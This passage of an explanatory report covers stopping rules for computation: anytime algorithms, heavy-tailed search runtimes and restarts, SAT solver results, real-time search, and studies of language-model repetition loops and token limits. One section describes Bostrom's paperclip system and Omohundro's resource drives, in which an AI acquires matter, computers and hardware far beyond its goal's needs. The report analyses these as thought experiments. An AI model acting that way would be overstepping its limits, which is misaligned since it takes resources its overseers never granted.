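2. At the maximum running time, the program has to stop, so each answer's value is known.
3. One step earlier, the method compares the value of stopping with the average value of continuing, using the results from the last step.
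4. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the start.

The result is a second table, which lists whether to stop or continue for every combination of quality and time. Most of the calculation happens beforehand, so the program only has to look up the right entry as it runs.

Checking progress can also take time, so Hansen and Zilberstein extended the method to choose how long to run before the next check, and whether to check at all before stopping. For example, a program might run for ten seconds without checking, then check every second as it nears a likely stopping point.

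Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, note that building the profile tables often means solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks. The tables must be rebuilt if the algorithm changes, and an average over many problems may not describe the current one. Their method instead fits a curve to the improvement seen so far in the current run and uses it to predict the rest.

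In tests on travelling-salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, rules that looked only one step ahead lost an average of 34% to 57% of the value with profiles made in advance and 14% to 37% with predictions made during the run. Rules that looked further ahead lost 1.8% to 3.7% with advance profiles and 1.1% to 1.6% with predictions made during the run. Looking further ahead therefore mattered much more than the source of the prediction. The fitted curves assume that returns generally diminish, so a program that shows no improvement and then suddenly finds an answer would remain difficult.

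### Reasoning about reasoning

Metareasoning also takes time. If a program spends ten seconds deciding whether a one-second calculation is worthwhile, it would have done better to run the calculation. The program could first decide how long to spend on metareasoning, but that decision takes time too, and a program that had to justify every such decision with an earlier one would never start.

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied when to stop computing for agents that plan as they go. Ordinary planning methods don't account for what happens while the agent plans. But a drone uses power to stay in place while it plans, and a Mars rover that plans for too long may be caught in a sandstorm.

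In Lin and colleagues' model, the agent can either take the action that its current plan recommends or choose a special action that continues planning for another step, during which the world may change. The best choice depends on both the state of the world and how far the planning has got, so the metareasoning problem is a larger planning problem that combines the two. They proved that solving it takes at most polynomially longer than running the original planning method, so the extra work is limited by a fixed power of the original running time, such as its square or cube.

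Lin and colleagues still call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" despite that result. Even a modest increase in computation is too much for an agent that is already short of time, and deciding how to divide the time between planning and metareasoning brings back the endless series of decisions. Their method of constructing the larger problem may also require running the planner to the end, when it is too late to decide when to stop. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step of planning will turn out.

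They therefore used an approximation. Their planner keeps an upper limit on each action's expected cost and lowers that limit as it works. The agent assumes that the next step of planning will lower each limit by no more than the previous step did. It then estimates whether the change could make another action look better, and whether that would be worth the delay. It also treats this as its last chance to plan, although it makes the same estimate again at the next step.

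Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid of 100 by 100 cells, where an agent had to reach a goal in changing winds. They ran each method 1,000 times under each set of conditions. In the basic version, the agent stayed in place while it planned, and following its initial rule of thumb led to about ten times the total penalty of an optimal route. The method beat all the simpler ones at every penalty tested for planning and moving, even those that used the best fixed amount of planning for each case. It also did well in a version where the starting cell carried a very high penalty. The agent learned little from planning there, so it quickly moved away and planned in a cell with a lower penalty.

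The agent did much worse when the wind carried it away from the goal while it planned. Its rule for deciding when planning was worthwhile made it plan at least once in each new cell, because it had no record there of how quickly planning improved its estimates. The wind then pushed it into another new cell, where it had to plan again. The agent performed well in many runs, but it sometimes got stuck in this way, and those runs raised the average. Planning for just one to three steps at the start was close to optimal.

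*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that, when the basic method is good, perfect metareasoning would often reach the same answer as no metareasoning but use more computation, while a limited amount can do better than either. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to language models, which can also spend too long on easy questions.

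Russell and Subramanian end the series of decisions by leaving them to the designer. Before the agent runs, the designer looks for the program that will perform best on a given machine in a given environment, which they call "bounded optimal". This program may use a crude stopping rule, such as a fixed number of steps, if calculating a better one would take too long. The designer still has to search for the program, but can spend months doing so. The result depends on the designer knowing what situations the program will encounter.

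### If computing costs nothing

All these stopping rules depend on a penalty for computing. If the penalty in the exponential example is zero, it is never best to stop, because quality keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it.

Good proved a general result behind this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Let *U*(*a*) be the utility of action *a*, and let *e* be a piece of information that the agent could get for free. If the agent acts now, it gets the highest expected utility available, max E[*U*(*a*)]. If it waits for *e*, it can choose the best action for each possible result. Good's theorem is that

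E[max E[*U*(*a*) | *e*]] ≥ max E[*U*(*a*)],

where the outer average on the left is over the possible results. The reason is simple. The agent could always ignore the information and take the action it would have taken anyway, so on average the information cannot make it worse off. If some result might lead it to a better action, waiting is strictly better. In the route example, a free calculation reduces the expected journey from 30 minutes to 27.5.

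The theorem is about evidence. Applying it to computing requires the extra assumption that a program's uncertainty about the result of a calculation behaves like uncertainty about the reading on a thermometer it has not checked. This assumption is needed because standard probability theory treats an agent as already knowing everything that follows logically from its beliefs, so such an agent could learn nothing new from a calculation. But a real program does not know the result of a long calculation before running it.

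If each further check has a small positive value, an agent that gets nothing until it acts could keep checking forever. It would end up with nothing, even though each decision to check once more looks right on its own. The problem disappears if the agent can act first and keep checking afterwards.

Nick Bostrom describes such an agent in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), a very capable AI system whose only goal is to make at least a million paperclips. The system makes a million and counts them. But it can never be completely certain it counted correctly, so it counts again, and it may build more computers and better sensors to reduce the remaining doubt. Bostrom calls this failure "infrastructure profusion", the conversion of large amounts of matter into equipment to serve a small goal.

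Steve Omohundro argued more broadly in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that computing and physical action both need space, time, matter and energy, so more of these would help with almost any goal. A system that works out the best way to reach its goal would therefore tend to acquire resources unless its goal gave it a reason not to. Neither argument depends on the system being malicious or valuing computers for their own sake.

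### Costs, satisfactory levels and real systems

One reply is that computing always carries some penalty. Even a very small penalty is enough to end the checking in many cases. Suppose the system starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, and each recount halves it. If the penalty for a recount is one millionth of the value of success, the system stops after 13 recounts. In the exponential example, cutting the penalty per second to a tenth adds only 11.5 seconds to the best running time. A program whose answers improve more slowly would run for much longer under the same penalty.

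The cost of computing gives an agent a reason to stop only if it affects the agent's own goal. If a system runs a paperclip factory and its goal refers only to paperclips, the owner's electricity bill gives it no reason to stop. A goal that included a deadline or a preference for early results would give it one.

A penalty for delay can also make faster hardware more attractive. In the exponential example, a computer ten times as fast would reduce the best running time from 11.5 seconds to 2.3 and raise the net value from 0.67 to 0.94. Another tenfold increase in speed would add only 0.05. An agent penalized for delay but not for acquiring hardware therefore has a reason to acquire more, although the benefit shrinks rapidly. To remove that reason, the net value must also account for the price of the hardware.

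Simon's satisficing is another reply. If the goal is to be 95% sure of having a million paperclips, the first count already gives more certainty than that, so the system has no reason to recount. Bostrom objects that a satisficing system may accept any plan that reaches the required level, including one that makes as many paperclips as possible. A designer who wants to rule out such extravagant plans has to limit resources separately.

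Real systems also probably do not maximise in the way these arguments assume. Russell and Subramanian point out that perfectly rational agents exist only in trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time. Actual programs follow whatever procedure their designers wrote or their training produced. For example, Lin and colleagues' agent could move or plan, but it had no action for acquiring another processor, so it could not have done so however high the value of computation was.

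An agent with access to a cloud account can obtain more computing. Even then, Omohundro's argument applies only to the extent that the agent compares plans by how well they serve a goal and recognises that extra computing would help.

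## Measurements of search programs with unpredictable running times

A stopping rule needs an estimate of how long a computation will take. For programs that solve puzzles by trial and error, that estimate can be hard to get even from thousands of test runs, because the same program may finish a puzzle immediately on one run and still be working on it days later on another.

### How one early choice traps a search

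Suppose a school has to schedule each of its exams on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday so that no student has two exams on the same day. With 20 exams there are 3²⁰ possible timetables, or about 3.5 billion, and each further exam triples the number. A program that checks a million timetables per second would take 58 minutes to check them all for 20 exams and six and a half years for 30.

Backtracking search skips most of this work by placing one exam at a time. If an exam clashes with an earlier one, the program tries the next slot. If all three slots clash, it goes back to the previous exam and moves it. For example, if the first two exams share a student, the program never checks the timetables that put both in the same slot, which make up a third of the total.

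But the program can waste a lot of time if an early choice is wrong. Suppose it places exams A and B first, then 18 exams that clash with nothing, and finally Y and Z, which clash with each other and with both A and B. If A is on Monday and B on Tuesday, then Y and Z both need Wednesday, which is impossible. The program reaches this conflict only at the end. It then tries all 3¹⁸ arrangements of the 18 other exams, about 387 million, before it moves B. If it had put B on Monday with A, it would have finished on the first pass.

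If the program picks slots at random, B joins A one time in three, and those runs end within about 30 steps. The other runs take hundreds of millions of steps. A program that stopped after 100 steps and started again with new choices would need three runs on average, or fewer than 300 steps.

Backtracking uses little memory because it stores only the current partial timetable. Some other methods store every partial result so that they can return to the most promising one. A program that stores a million results per second, at ten bytes each, fills 32 gigabytes of memory in 53 minutes, so with that much memory it would run out before reaching a two-hour time limit.

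### Ten thousand runs on one problem

Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, reported that the running times of these search programs follow heavy-tailed distributions, which they believed nobody had found in pure computation before. With Henry Kautz, they published a fuller study, *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000). Their problems included school timetables, sports fixtures, parcel deliveries, circuit design and the completion of Latin squares, which are grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column.

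They made one change to some of the fastest search programs of the time. When a program's rule of thumb rated several choices as equally good, or nearly so, the program picked one at random. It still kept track of what it had tried, so every run would eventually find a solution if one existed.

They then ran the program 10,000 times on the same Latin square, an 11-by-11 grid with 30% of its cells filled in. Half the runs backtracked at most once, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. The median soon settled at one backtrack, while the average kept jumping with more runs. On a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, and 5% were unfinished after a million.

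The difficulty therefore came from both the problem and the program's choices. Gomes and colleagues suggest that a few critical choices largely determine the rest, as A and B do in the exam example. In short runs the program happens to make these choices correctly early on, while in very long runs it makes them incorrectly and then rearranges everything else.

### What an infinite average would mean

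In a normal distribution, extreme values quickly become so rare that they can be ignored. A heavy-tailed distribution has far more of them. The probability that a run takes longer than *x* is roughly

P(*X* > *x*) ≈ *C* × *x*^(−α),

where *C* is a constant and α is between 0 and 2. The smaller α is, the more often very long runs occur. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the average of a sample tends to grow as the sample gets larger. In eight cases that Gomes and colleagues measured, α ranged from 0.10 to 0.67.

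This makes it very hard to choose a time limit for a single run. If α is 0.5, a limit 100 times as long reduces the share of unfinished runs only by a factor of 10. For example, if 5% of runs are unfinished after a minute, 0.5% are still unfinished after an hour and 40 minutes. Basing the limit on the average time of test runs doesn't help much, because that average depends mostly on the longest run in the test.

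The true average can't be infinite, since a finite puzzle has a finite number of cases. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their distributions "truncated". But the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, so a program working on a large one will rarely get through them all. Gomes and colleagues usually stopped runs at a million backtracks, so the shape of the curve beyond that point is an extrapolation.

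Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail for problems without a solution, where the program has to rule out every possibility, whatever the order. Some easy problems had no heavy tail either, and neither did a local search program, which starts from a complete but faulty answer and repairs it step by step.

### The arithmetic of restarts

Suppose a program stops each run at a cutoff *c* and starts again with new random choices. If a run finishes within the cutoff with probability *p*, the program needs 1/*p* runs on average. The expected total time is therefore

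E[min(*X*, *c*)] / *p*,

where the top line is the average time spent on each run, including those that the cutoff ends.

If half the runs of a search take 1 second and half take 1,000, the average without restarts is 500.5 seconds. Restarting any run that hasn't finished after 1 second cuts the average to 2 seconds, because each attempt takes 1 second and half succeed. Long delays also become very unlikely, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024.

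The average running time depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.9 seconds, the program never finishes. With a cutoff of 10 seconds, it takes 11 seconds on average. With a cutoff of 999 seconds, it takes 1,000 seconds on average, twice as long as with no restarts, because it repeatedly stops runs one second before they would finish.

Gomes and colleagues measured the same pattern on a delivery problem with 2,160 yes-or-no variables:

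| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff, more than 99% of runs fail, yet the program finishes about 165 times sooner than with the longest cutoff. In clock time, the original program, which made no random choices, took 108 minutes on this problem, while the version with restarts averaged 95 seconds. The version with restarts took 165 seconds to solve a circuit problem that the original had not solved in 24 hours. On a block-stacking puzzle whose running times showed no heavy tail, restarts reduced the time only from 30 minutes to 23.

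These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of restarts, because the times leave out the trial runs needed to find a good cutoff. Where they could, Gomes and colleagues first ran the program up to 10,000 times to find one. For the hardest problems they used trial and error, starting with low cutoffs.

### Restarting without a known cutoff

In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published a sequence of run lengths for programs whose running times are completely unknown:

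1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then adds a number twice as large as the last. The first 15 runs are eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. Each length therefore gets eight units of time, so the program has spent a quarter of its time on whichever of these lengths is best. Doubling the longest run adds only one more length, so each length's share of the time falls slowly.

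The guarantee comes from this slow fall. If the best possible strategy for a program takes an expected time of *L*, Luby's sequence takes at most a constant times *L* log *L* on average. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), a paper on planning robot movements, notes that no strategy without advance knowledge can improve on this bound in the worst case. In the example with runs of 1 and 1,000 seconds, Luby's sequence averages about 2.2 seconds, close to the best possible 2. Doubling the run length after every failure averages about 6.5 seconds because it never goes back to short runs.

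The guarantee doesn't specify the size of the constant, and Gomes and colleagues found that in practice the sequence often took too long to reach runs of a useful length. If someone knows the full distribution of running times, a single fixed cutoff is best. With partial knowledge or a firm deadline, the best schedule lies between the fixed cutoff and the sequence, and is harder to work out.

### When a fresh start wastes the work

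A restart is worthwhile when the current run would need more time to finish, on average, than a new attempt. This is often true if running times vary widely, because a run that has taken much longer than usual has probably made a bad choice early. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts are effective for all long-tailed running times, a broader class than the heavy-tailed ones, and applies the result to local search.

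Restarting makes no difference if a run has the same chance of finishing in each second, however long it has lasted. It does harm if all runs take about the same time. Suppose a run is equally likely to take any time between 9 and 11 seconds. A cutoff of 10 seconds almost doubles the average time, from 10 seconds to 19.5, and with a cutoff of 8 seconds no run ever finishes.

Restarting a search helps only if each run makes new random choices. The deterministic 12-second job from the start of this report never finishes under a 10-second cutoff, and it takes 76 seconds under Luby's sequence. Plain backtracking can also prove that no valid timetable exists by ruling out every case, but a fixed cutoff that is too low always ends the run before the proof is complete. Cutoffs that keep growing, as Luby's do, avoid this problem. Restarting a search on one's own processor harms nobody else, whereas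 retries can overload a shared service.

### Restarts that keep what the program has learned

Current solvers lose much less when they restart. Most of the research concerns satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables so that every condition in a list holds. Engineers translate many other problems into this form, including making timetables and checking circuits.

When a modern SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and records a new condition, called a learned clause, that rules out that combination. In the exam example, it would record that A on Monday and B on Tuesday cannot go together, then go straight back to B, skipping the 18 exams in between. According to *G-RRM* (2026), when the solver restarts, it clears its current choices but keeps its most useful learned clauses, its scores for which variables matter and the last value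 it gave each variable. It deletes less useful clauses to save memory.

These solvers restart often. Some still use Luby's sequence, but *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) reports that most have switched to the method of the solver Glucose, which restarts when its recently learned clauses are worse than usual. The leading solvers Kissat and CaDiCaL alternate between two modes with different restart frequencies (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2024).

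Li, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers*, write that researchers no longer accept heavy-tailed running times as the explanation for why restarts help solvers that learn clauses. Another hypothesis is that a restart shortens the list of current choices, which leads to more useful learned clauses.

Restarts may still help partly by letting a solver escape early mistakes. Li and colleagues constructed a family of problems with a small set of switches, ten when the size *n* is 1,024. If all the switches are set to 1, the rest of the problem is easy. Any other setting leads to a part with no solution. A solver without restarts must prove that no solution exists there before it can leave, and this nearly always takes exponential time. An idealised solver with restarts sets the switches at random and tries again if any is 0.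 Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/*n*, so after *n*² attempts the chance of failure is at most exp(−*n*). Li and colleagues also proved that restarts add no comparable power to some other types of solver.

### How much the best solvers leave unfinished

Solver competitions give each program the same problems and the same time limit. In the 2025 SAT Competition, the limit was 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reported that the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400 problems. In July 2026, the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, whose problems use weighted sums of yes-or-no variables, allowed an hour of processor time.

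| Competition | Solver | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT 2025, main track | Winner | 327 of 400 | 18% |
| Pseudo-Boolean 2026, find any solution | Winner | 399 of 492 | 19% |
| Pseudo-Boolean 2026, find any solution | All solvers combined | 464 of 492 | 6% |
| Pseudo-Boolean 2026, find the best solution | Winner | 369 of 585 | 37% |
| Pseudo-Boolean 2026, find the best solution | All solvers combined | 444 of 585 | 24% |

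The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) limited the number of easy problems, so these shares do not show how often a solver fails in everyday use. In the last two rows, "unsolved" means that the solver did not prove it had the best solution, though it may have had a good one. The combined figures show that different solvers fail on different problems, so running a second solver may solve more problems than giving the first one more time.

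More hardware also brought limited gains. In the 2026 SAT Competition, the parallel solver Mallob solved 300 problems with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per problem, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by SAtRes, the research group that develops Mallob. With 800 cores and 200 seconds per problem, which allowed five times as much processor time, it solved 301.

Memory was also a limit. In 2025, Codel and colleagues moved the main track to machines with 30 gigabytes of memory, although developers had been used to 128. Several runs crashed after allocating 20 gigabytes, either while reading a huge problem or while checking a long proof.

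The 2026 rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* count an unfinished run as taking 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. This keeps the average finite, but how long the run would have taken remains unknown.

### Search that acts before it finishes

A robot often can't wait 5,000 seconds for a complete plan. In real-time search, the program has a fixed amount of time to choose each action. It looks a limited distance ahead, moves toward the most promising place it has found, and searches again from its new position.

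Richard Korf introduced an early method, RTA* (Real-Time A*), in 1990, based on A*, a standard method that finds a shortest route before the agent moves. RTA* examines the nearby positions, adds the distance to each one to an estimate of the distance left, and takes one step toward the position with the lowest total. It also raises its estimate for the position it is leaving. Without this, an agent could step out of a dead end, return because the dead end still looked closest to the goal, and repeat this forever. A later method, LSS-LRTA*, updates the estimates for the whole area it has searched and commits to the full path to the edge of that area.

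Because the agent moves before the search is complete, no real-time method can guarantee the shortest route, and the agent may visit the same places many times. In *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, O'Ceallaigh and Ruml compared the total time to reach the goal, including planning, on four hand-made maps. The unit of time is the duration of one move, in which the program could examine ten positions.

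| Map | A* | RTA* | LSS-LRTA* | Mo'RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 166 | 1,666 | 3,500 | 241 |
| Wall | 102 | 723 | 523 | 140 |
| Slalom | 177 | 2,168 | 382 | 161 |
| Uniform | 29,578 | 2,997 | 3,195 | 2,997 |

Among the nested dead ends, A* planned for 90 units and then needed 76 moves, while RTA* made about 1,665 moves. On the uniform map, A* spent 27,180 units planning a route of about 2,400 moves before it moved. RTA* took a route 25% longer but arrived in a tenth of the time.

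O’Ceallaigh and Ruml's method, Mo'RTS, decides during the search whether to keep planning and how many moves to commit to. On every map, it either beat both A* and RTA* or came close to the better of the two. The maps let the agent retrace its steps, so a bad move could only delay it. If a move is irreversible, such as driving down a slope too steep to climb, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead may never reach its goal.

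## Experiments on what makes language models run to their limit

A language model can repeat the same sentence until it reaches its token limit. It can also use up the limit on reasoning that doesn't repeat but never reaches an answer. Experiments on open models, which anyone can download and run, explain the repetition fairly well. Tests of the leading commercial models mostly show only how often the models gave no answer.

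### Loops on a mathematics contest

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They collected 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. They counted an answer as a loop if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

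All nine models looped at temperature 0, and within each family the smaller ones looped more. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) looped in 76% of its answers, while the version with 32 billion looped in 37%.

Some of the small models were "students", which learn by imitating text from a larger "teacher". OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues point to errors in learning as a key cause.

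Models also looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the 20 hardest problems and 13% of the time on the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would present it, which happened more on easy problems because they solved more of them.

Pipis and colleagues deliberately used a strict definition of a loop. When they instead counted any 10 tokens that appeared 10 times, OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping rate rose from 30% to 84%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a calculation that kept using the same expression.

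### When the easy step wins

In one contest problem, 12 letters form six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and the solver has to find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B began well and then repeated that "the word is the pair sorted" until it ran out of tokens. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 counted a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

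Their explanation is that restating a fact is easy to learn, while the right next step in a proof is hard to tell apart from several wrong ones. Suppose five kinds of situation are equally common in the training text, and each has its own correct next step. In the text, the correct step comes next 70% of the time, and an easy, circular step, such as restating the problem, comes next 30% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the five situations does best in training by matching the overall frequencies, so it gives the circular step a probability of 0.3 and each of the five correct steps 0.7/5 = 0.14.

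At temperature 0 the model then takes the circular step, although steps that make progress were more than twice as common in its training text. The circular step leads back to the same situation, where the model makes the same choice again. In general, if the circular step has probability *p* and the model can't distinguish between *n* steps that make progress, each of those gets (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3, the model would move on if there were only two such steps, since each would get 0.35, but it loops if there are three or more.

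Pipis and colleagues tested this on a star-shaped graph, in which five paths lead from a hub and one of them ends at the goal. They trained a small model on walks that moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the hub is hard, because every later point has a single way forward. At temperature 0, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. With shorter paths, the model learned the correct choice at the hub and the loops almost disappeared.

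### Returning to the same mistake

In some loops, the model makes progress but reaches the same dead end each time. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B reached a contradiction, then several times restarted its analysis, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction.

In a second experiment on the star graph, Pipis and colleagues removed the hard choice. The training walks followed any of the five paths with equal probability, went to the end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. The model learned probabilities close to 20% for each path, but its small errors tended to favour the same paths on every visit to the start. At temperature 0, it entered its most-visited path almost 12 times per walk on average and found the goal in 44% of cases.

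The bias must come partly from what the model learned, not only from copying its own earlier choice. Its second-ranked path also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, even though the model never took that path and so had no earlier choice of it to copy.

Changing the training walks to slightly favour unvisited paths eliminated these loops at temperature 0. The star-graph figures come from a corrected version of the study. Taehyun Kim told Pipis and colleagues about a programming error, and they retrained the affected models. Their main conclusions did not change, and the error did not affect the contest results.

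### Why randomness helps only partly

Developers usually recommend a fairly high temperature for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. In the example with five confusable steps, a model at temperature 1 takes the right step 14% of the time instead of never. The randomness lets it leave the loop but doesn't make it better at identifying the right step. If every wrong step leads back to the same point, it needs about seven attempts on average, while a model that had learned the training text perfectly would need 1.4.

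The star graph experiments showed the same thing. In a version of the first experiment whose training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and only 72% reached the goal within the token limit. In the second experiment, where the errors were small, every tested temperature above 0 raised the success rate to about 99%, and walks at temperature 1 were no longer than the teacher's. Raising the temperature therefore works well for correcting slight biases, but poorly when the model never learned a step. The contest results fit this, since the student models stopped looping at high temperatures but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

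### Loops that become harder to leave

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied how loops end. If *e*₁ is the chance of leaving the loop during the next repetition, *e*₂ the chance during the one after that, and so on, the probability that the loop lasts at least *m* more repetitions is

(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₘ).

If the chance of escape stays at 10%, the probability that a loop is still running after 50 repetitions is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the chance instead halves each time, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on, this probability never falls below 0.81, so about 81% of loops go on forever. In general, some loops never end if the chances of escape add up to a finite number; otherwise, every loop eventually ends.

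Even if the chances of leaving a loop at each repetition add up to infinity, the loop may run for a very long time. If the chance is 10% at the first repetition, 10%/2 at the second, 10%/3 at the third and so on, every loop ends eventually, but about 24% are still running after a million repetitions. Gomes and colleagues found the same kind of heavy tail in search programs.

Repetition makes escape less likely in practice, because a model becomes more confident in a continuation that has already appeared many times. Chen and Wang measured this by giving 11 open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, text that repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the typical chance of leaving the loop in one repetition was 1 in 10 for one Llama model and about 1 in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. Pipis and colleagues produced a similar effect on the star graph by making one in a thousand training examples a pure loop.

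Many systems then remove the remaining chance of leaving the loop. A common filter called top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to a set total such as 90%. If the loop's next token alone has a probability of at least 90%, the filter discards every alternative. The loop is locked when this happens at every token in the repeated text. With top-p set to 90%, between 71% and 100% of the tested passages were still locked at the end, depending on the model. Without the filter, none were locked, because every token kept some chance of being chosen.

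However, turning off the filter is not enough to stop the looping. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 pieces of structured output, such as tables, lists and JSON, a standard data format. With the model's usual settings, 59 outputs looped until they reached the limit of 3,000 tokens. With no filter and the same temperature, 53 did. A tiny chance of escaping a loop helps little when the token limit allows only a hundred repetitions.

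### A penalty that grows with each repetition

Models loop much more often when they write structured output than when they write prose. With the usual settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its structured answers and none of its prose answers, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of its structured answers and 7% of its prose answers. Three other models looped in between 1% and 34% of their structured answers.

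One existing remedy, DRY, lowers a token's score if choosing it would extend a passage that has appeared before, and lowers it more for longer matches. To protect formatting, it starts measuring the match again at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Structured text is full of these marks, so the penalty never gets large enough to stop a loop. Chen and Wang collected 199 loops that occurred despite DRY, and none had more than seven tokens between one such mark and the next.

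One remedy for looping is a penalty based on how many times the same continuation has already occurred. The penalty starts at 0.8 on the second recurrence and triples with each further one, reaching 64.8 on the sixth. By then it exceeds the strongest measured preference for staying in a loop, which was 37.6 on the same scale. Tests of the remedy covered 1,800 structured outputs from five models.

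| Penalty | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY plus the new penalty | 34 | 0 |
| New penalty alone | 92 | 1 |

These penalties can also suppress useful repetition. DRY reduced accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. The new penalty alone left accuracy at its usual level. When users asked for a text to be repeated word for word, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%, with or without the new penalty. On a stricter copying test, the new penalty alone roughly halved the number of successes.

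The two studies of loops tested only open models, mostly small ones, and did not measure loops in the largest commercial models. In Chen and Wang's tests, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters looped in 4.5% of its answers, compared with 15.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model on the same prompts.

### Reasoning that uses up the allowance

A model that never repeats itself can still run out of tokens before it answers. *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) tested a locally run Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 1,536 tokens per completion. In 42 of 234 completions (18%), the model used all its tokens on reasoning and returned no text. That limit is about a sixteenth of the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI suggests reserving for its own reasoning models.

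*ABACUS* (2026) compared a Qwen model's responses under different limits, with 4,074 responses at each limit. The prompts also changed with the limit, so the comparison does not isolate the limit's effect.

| Token ceiling | Responses stopped at the ceiling | Accuracy, all responses | Accuracy when it answered | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 96 | 61.8% | 62.9% | 2.0 |
| 768 | 427 | 60.8% | 66.9% | 6.5 |
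| 8,192 | 5 | 68.7% | 68.8% | 19.8 |
| 32,768 | 0 | 75.2% | 75.3% | 116.9 |

From the first row to the second, the completed answers got better, but so many more answers were left unfinished that overall accuracy fell. Judging by completed answers alone would therefore favor the worse setting. The highest token limit gave the best results but took 18 times as long as the 768-token setting, so it would be useless to a system with a ten-second deadline.

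Most tests mark an unfinished answer as wrong. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats it as a separate outcome, because a run that stops at 8,000 tokens shows only that the model needed more than 8,000. The distinction is especially useful when one model grades another. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) points out that a grader gives no verdict if it uses its whole budget thinking. A solution that needs approval from a majority of graders can therefore fail without any of them rejecting it.

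### What a larger allowance changes

Raising the length limit usually helps. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), 413 of 15,385 reasoning runs (2.7%) stopped at the limit. The study reran 408 failed cases with a limit of about 64,000 tokens, twice the original, and 341 produced a valid answer while 67 still did not.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, making a task longer until each model failed. With reasoning on, 16 of the models ran out of their 8,192 tokens before they gave enough wrong answers to fail. Given four times as many tokens, eight of the 16, including the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran out again, though on longer versions of the task.

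Extra reasoning sometimes has no benefit, which researchers call overthinking. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) had models identify an article by asking questions about it. At its high-effort setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning about a single question and reached its 64,000-token output limit before completing the visible answer. Raising the limit did not help, because the reasoning grew to fill it. At medium effort, the same model did better than two competing models at high effort. Reducing the reasoning effort may therefore be the first remedy to try for an empty answer, at least on tasks like this one.

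### Missing answers from frontier models

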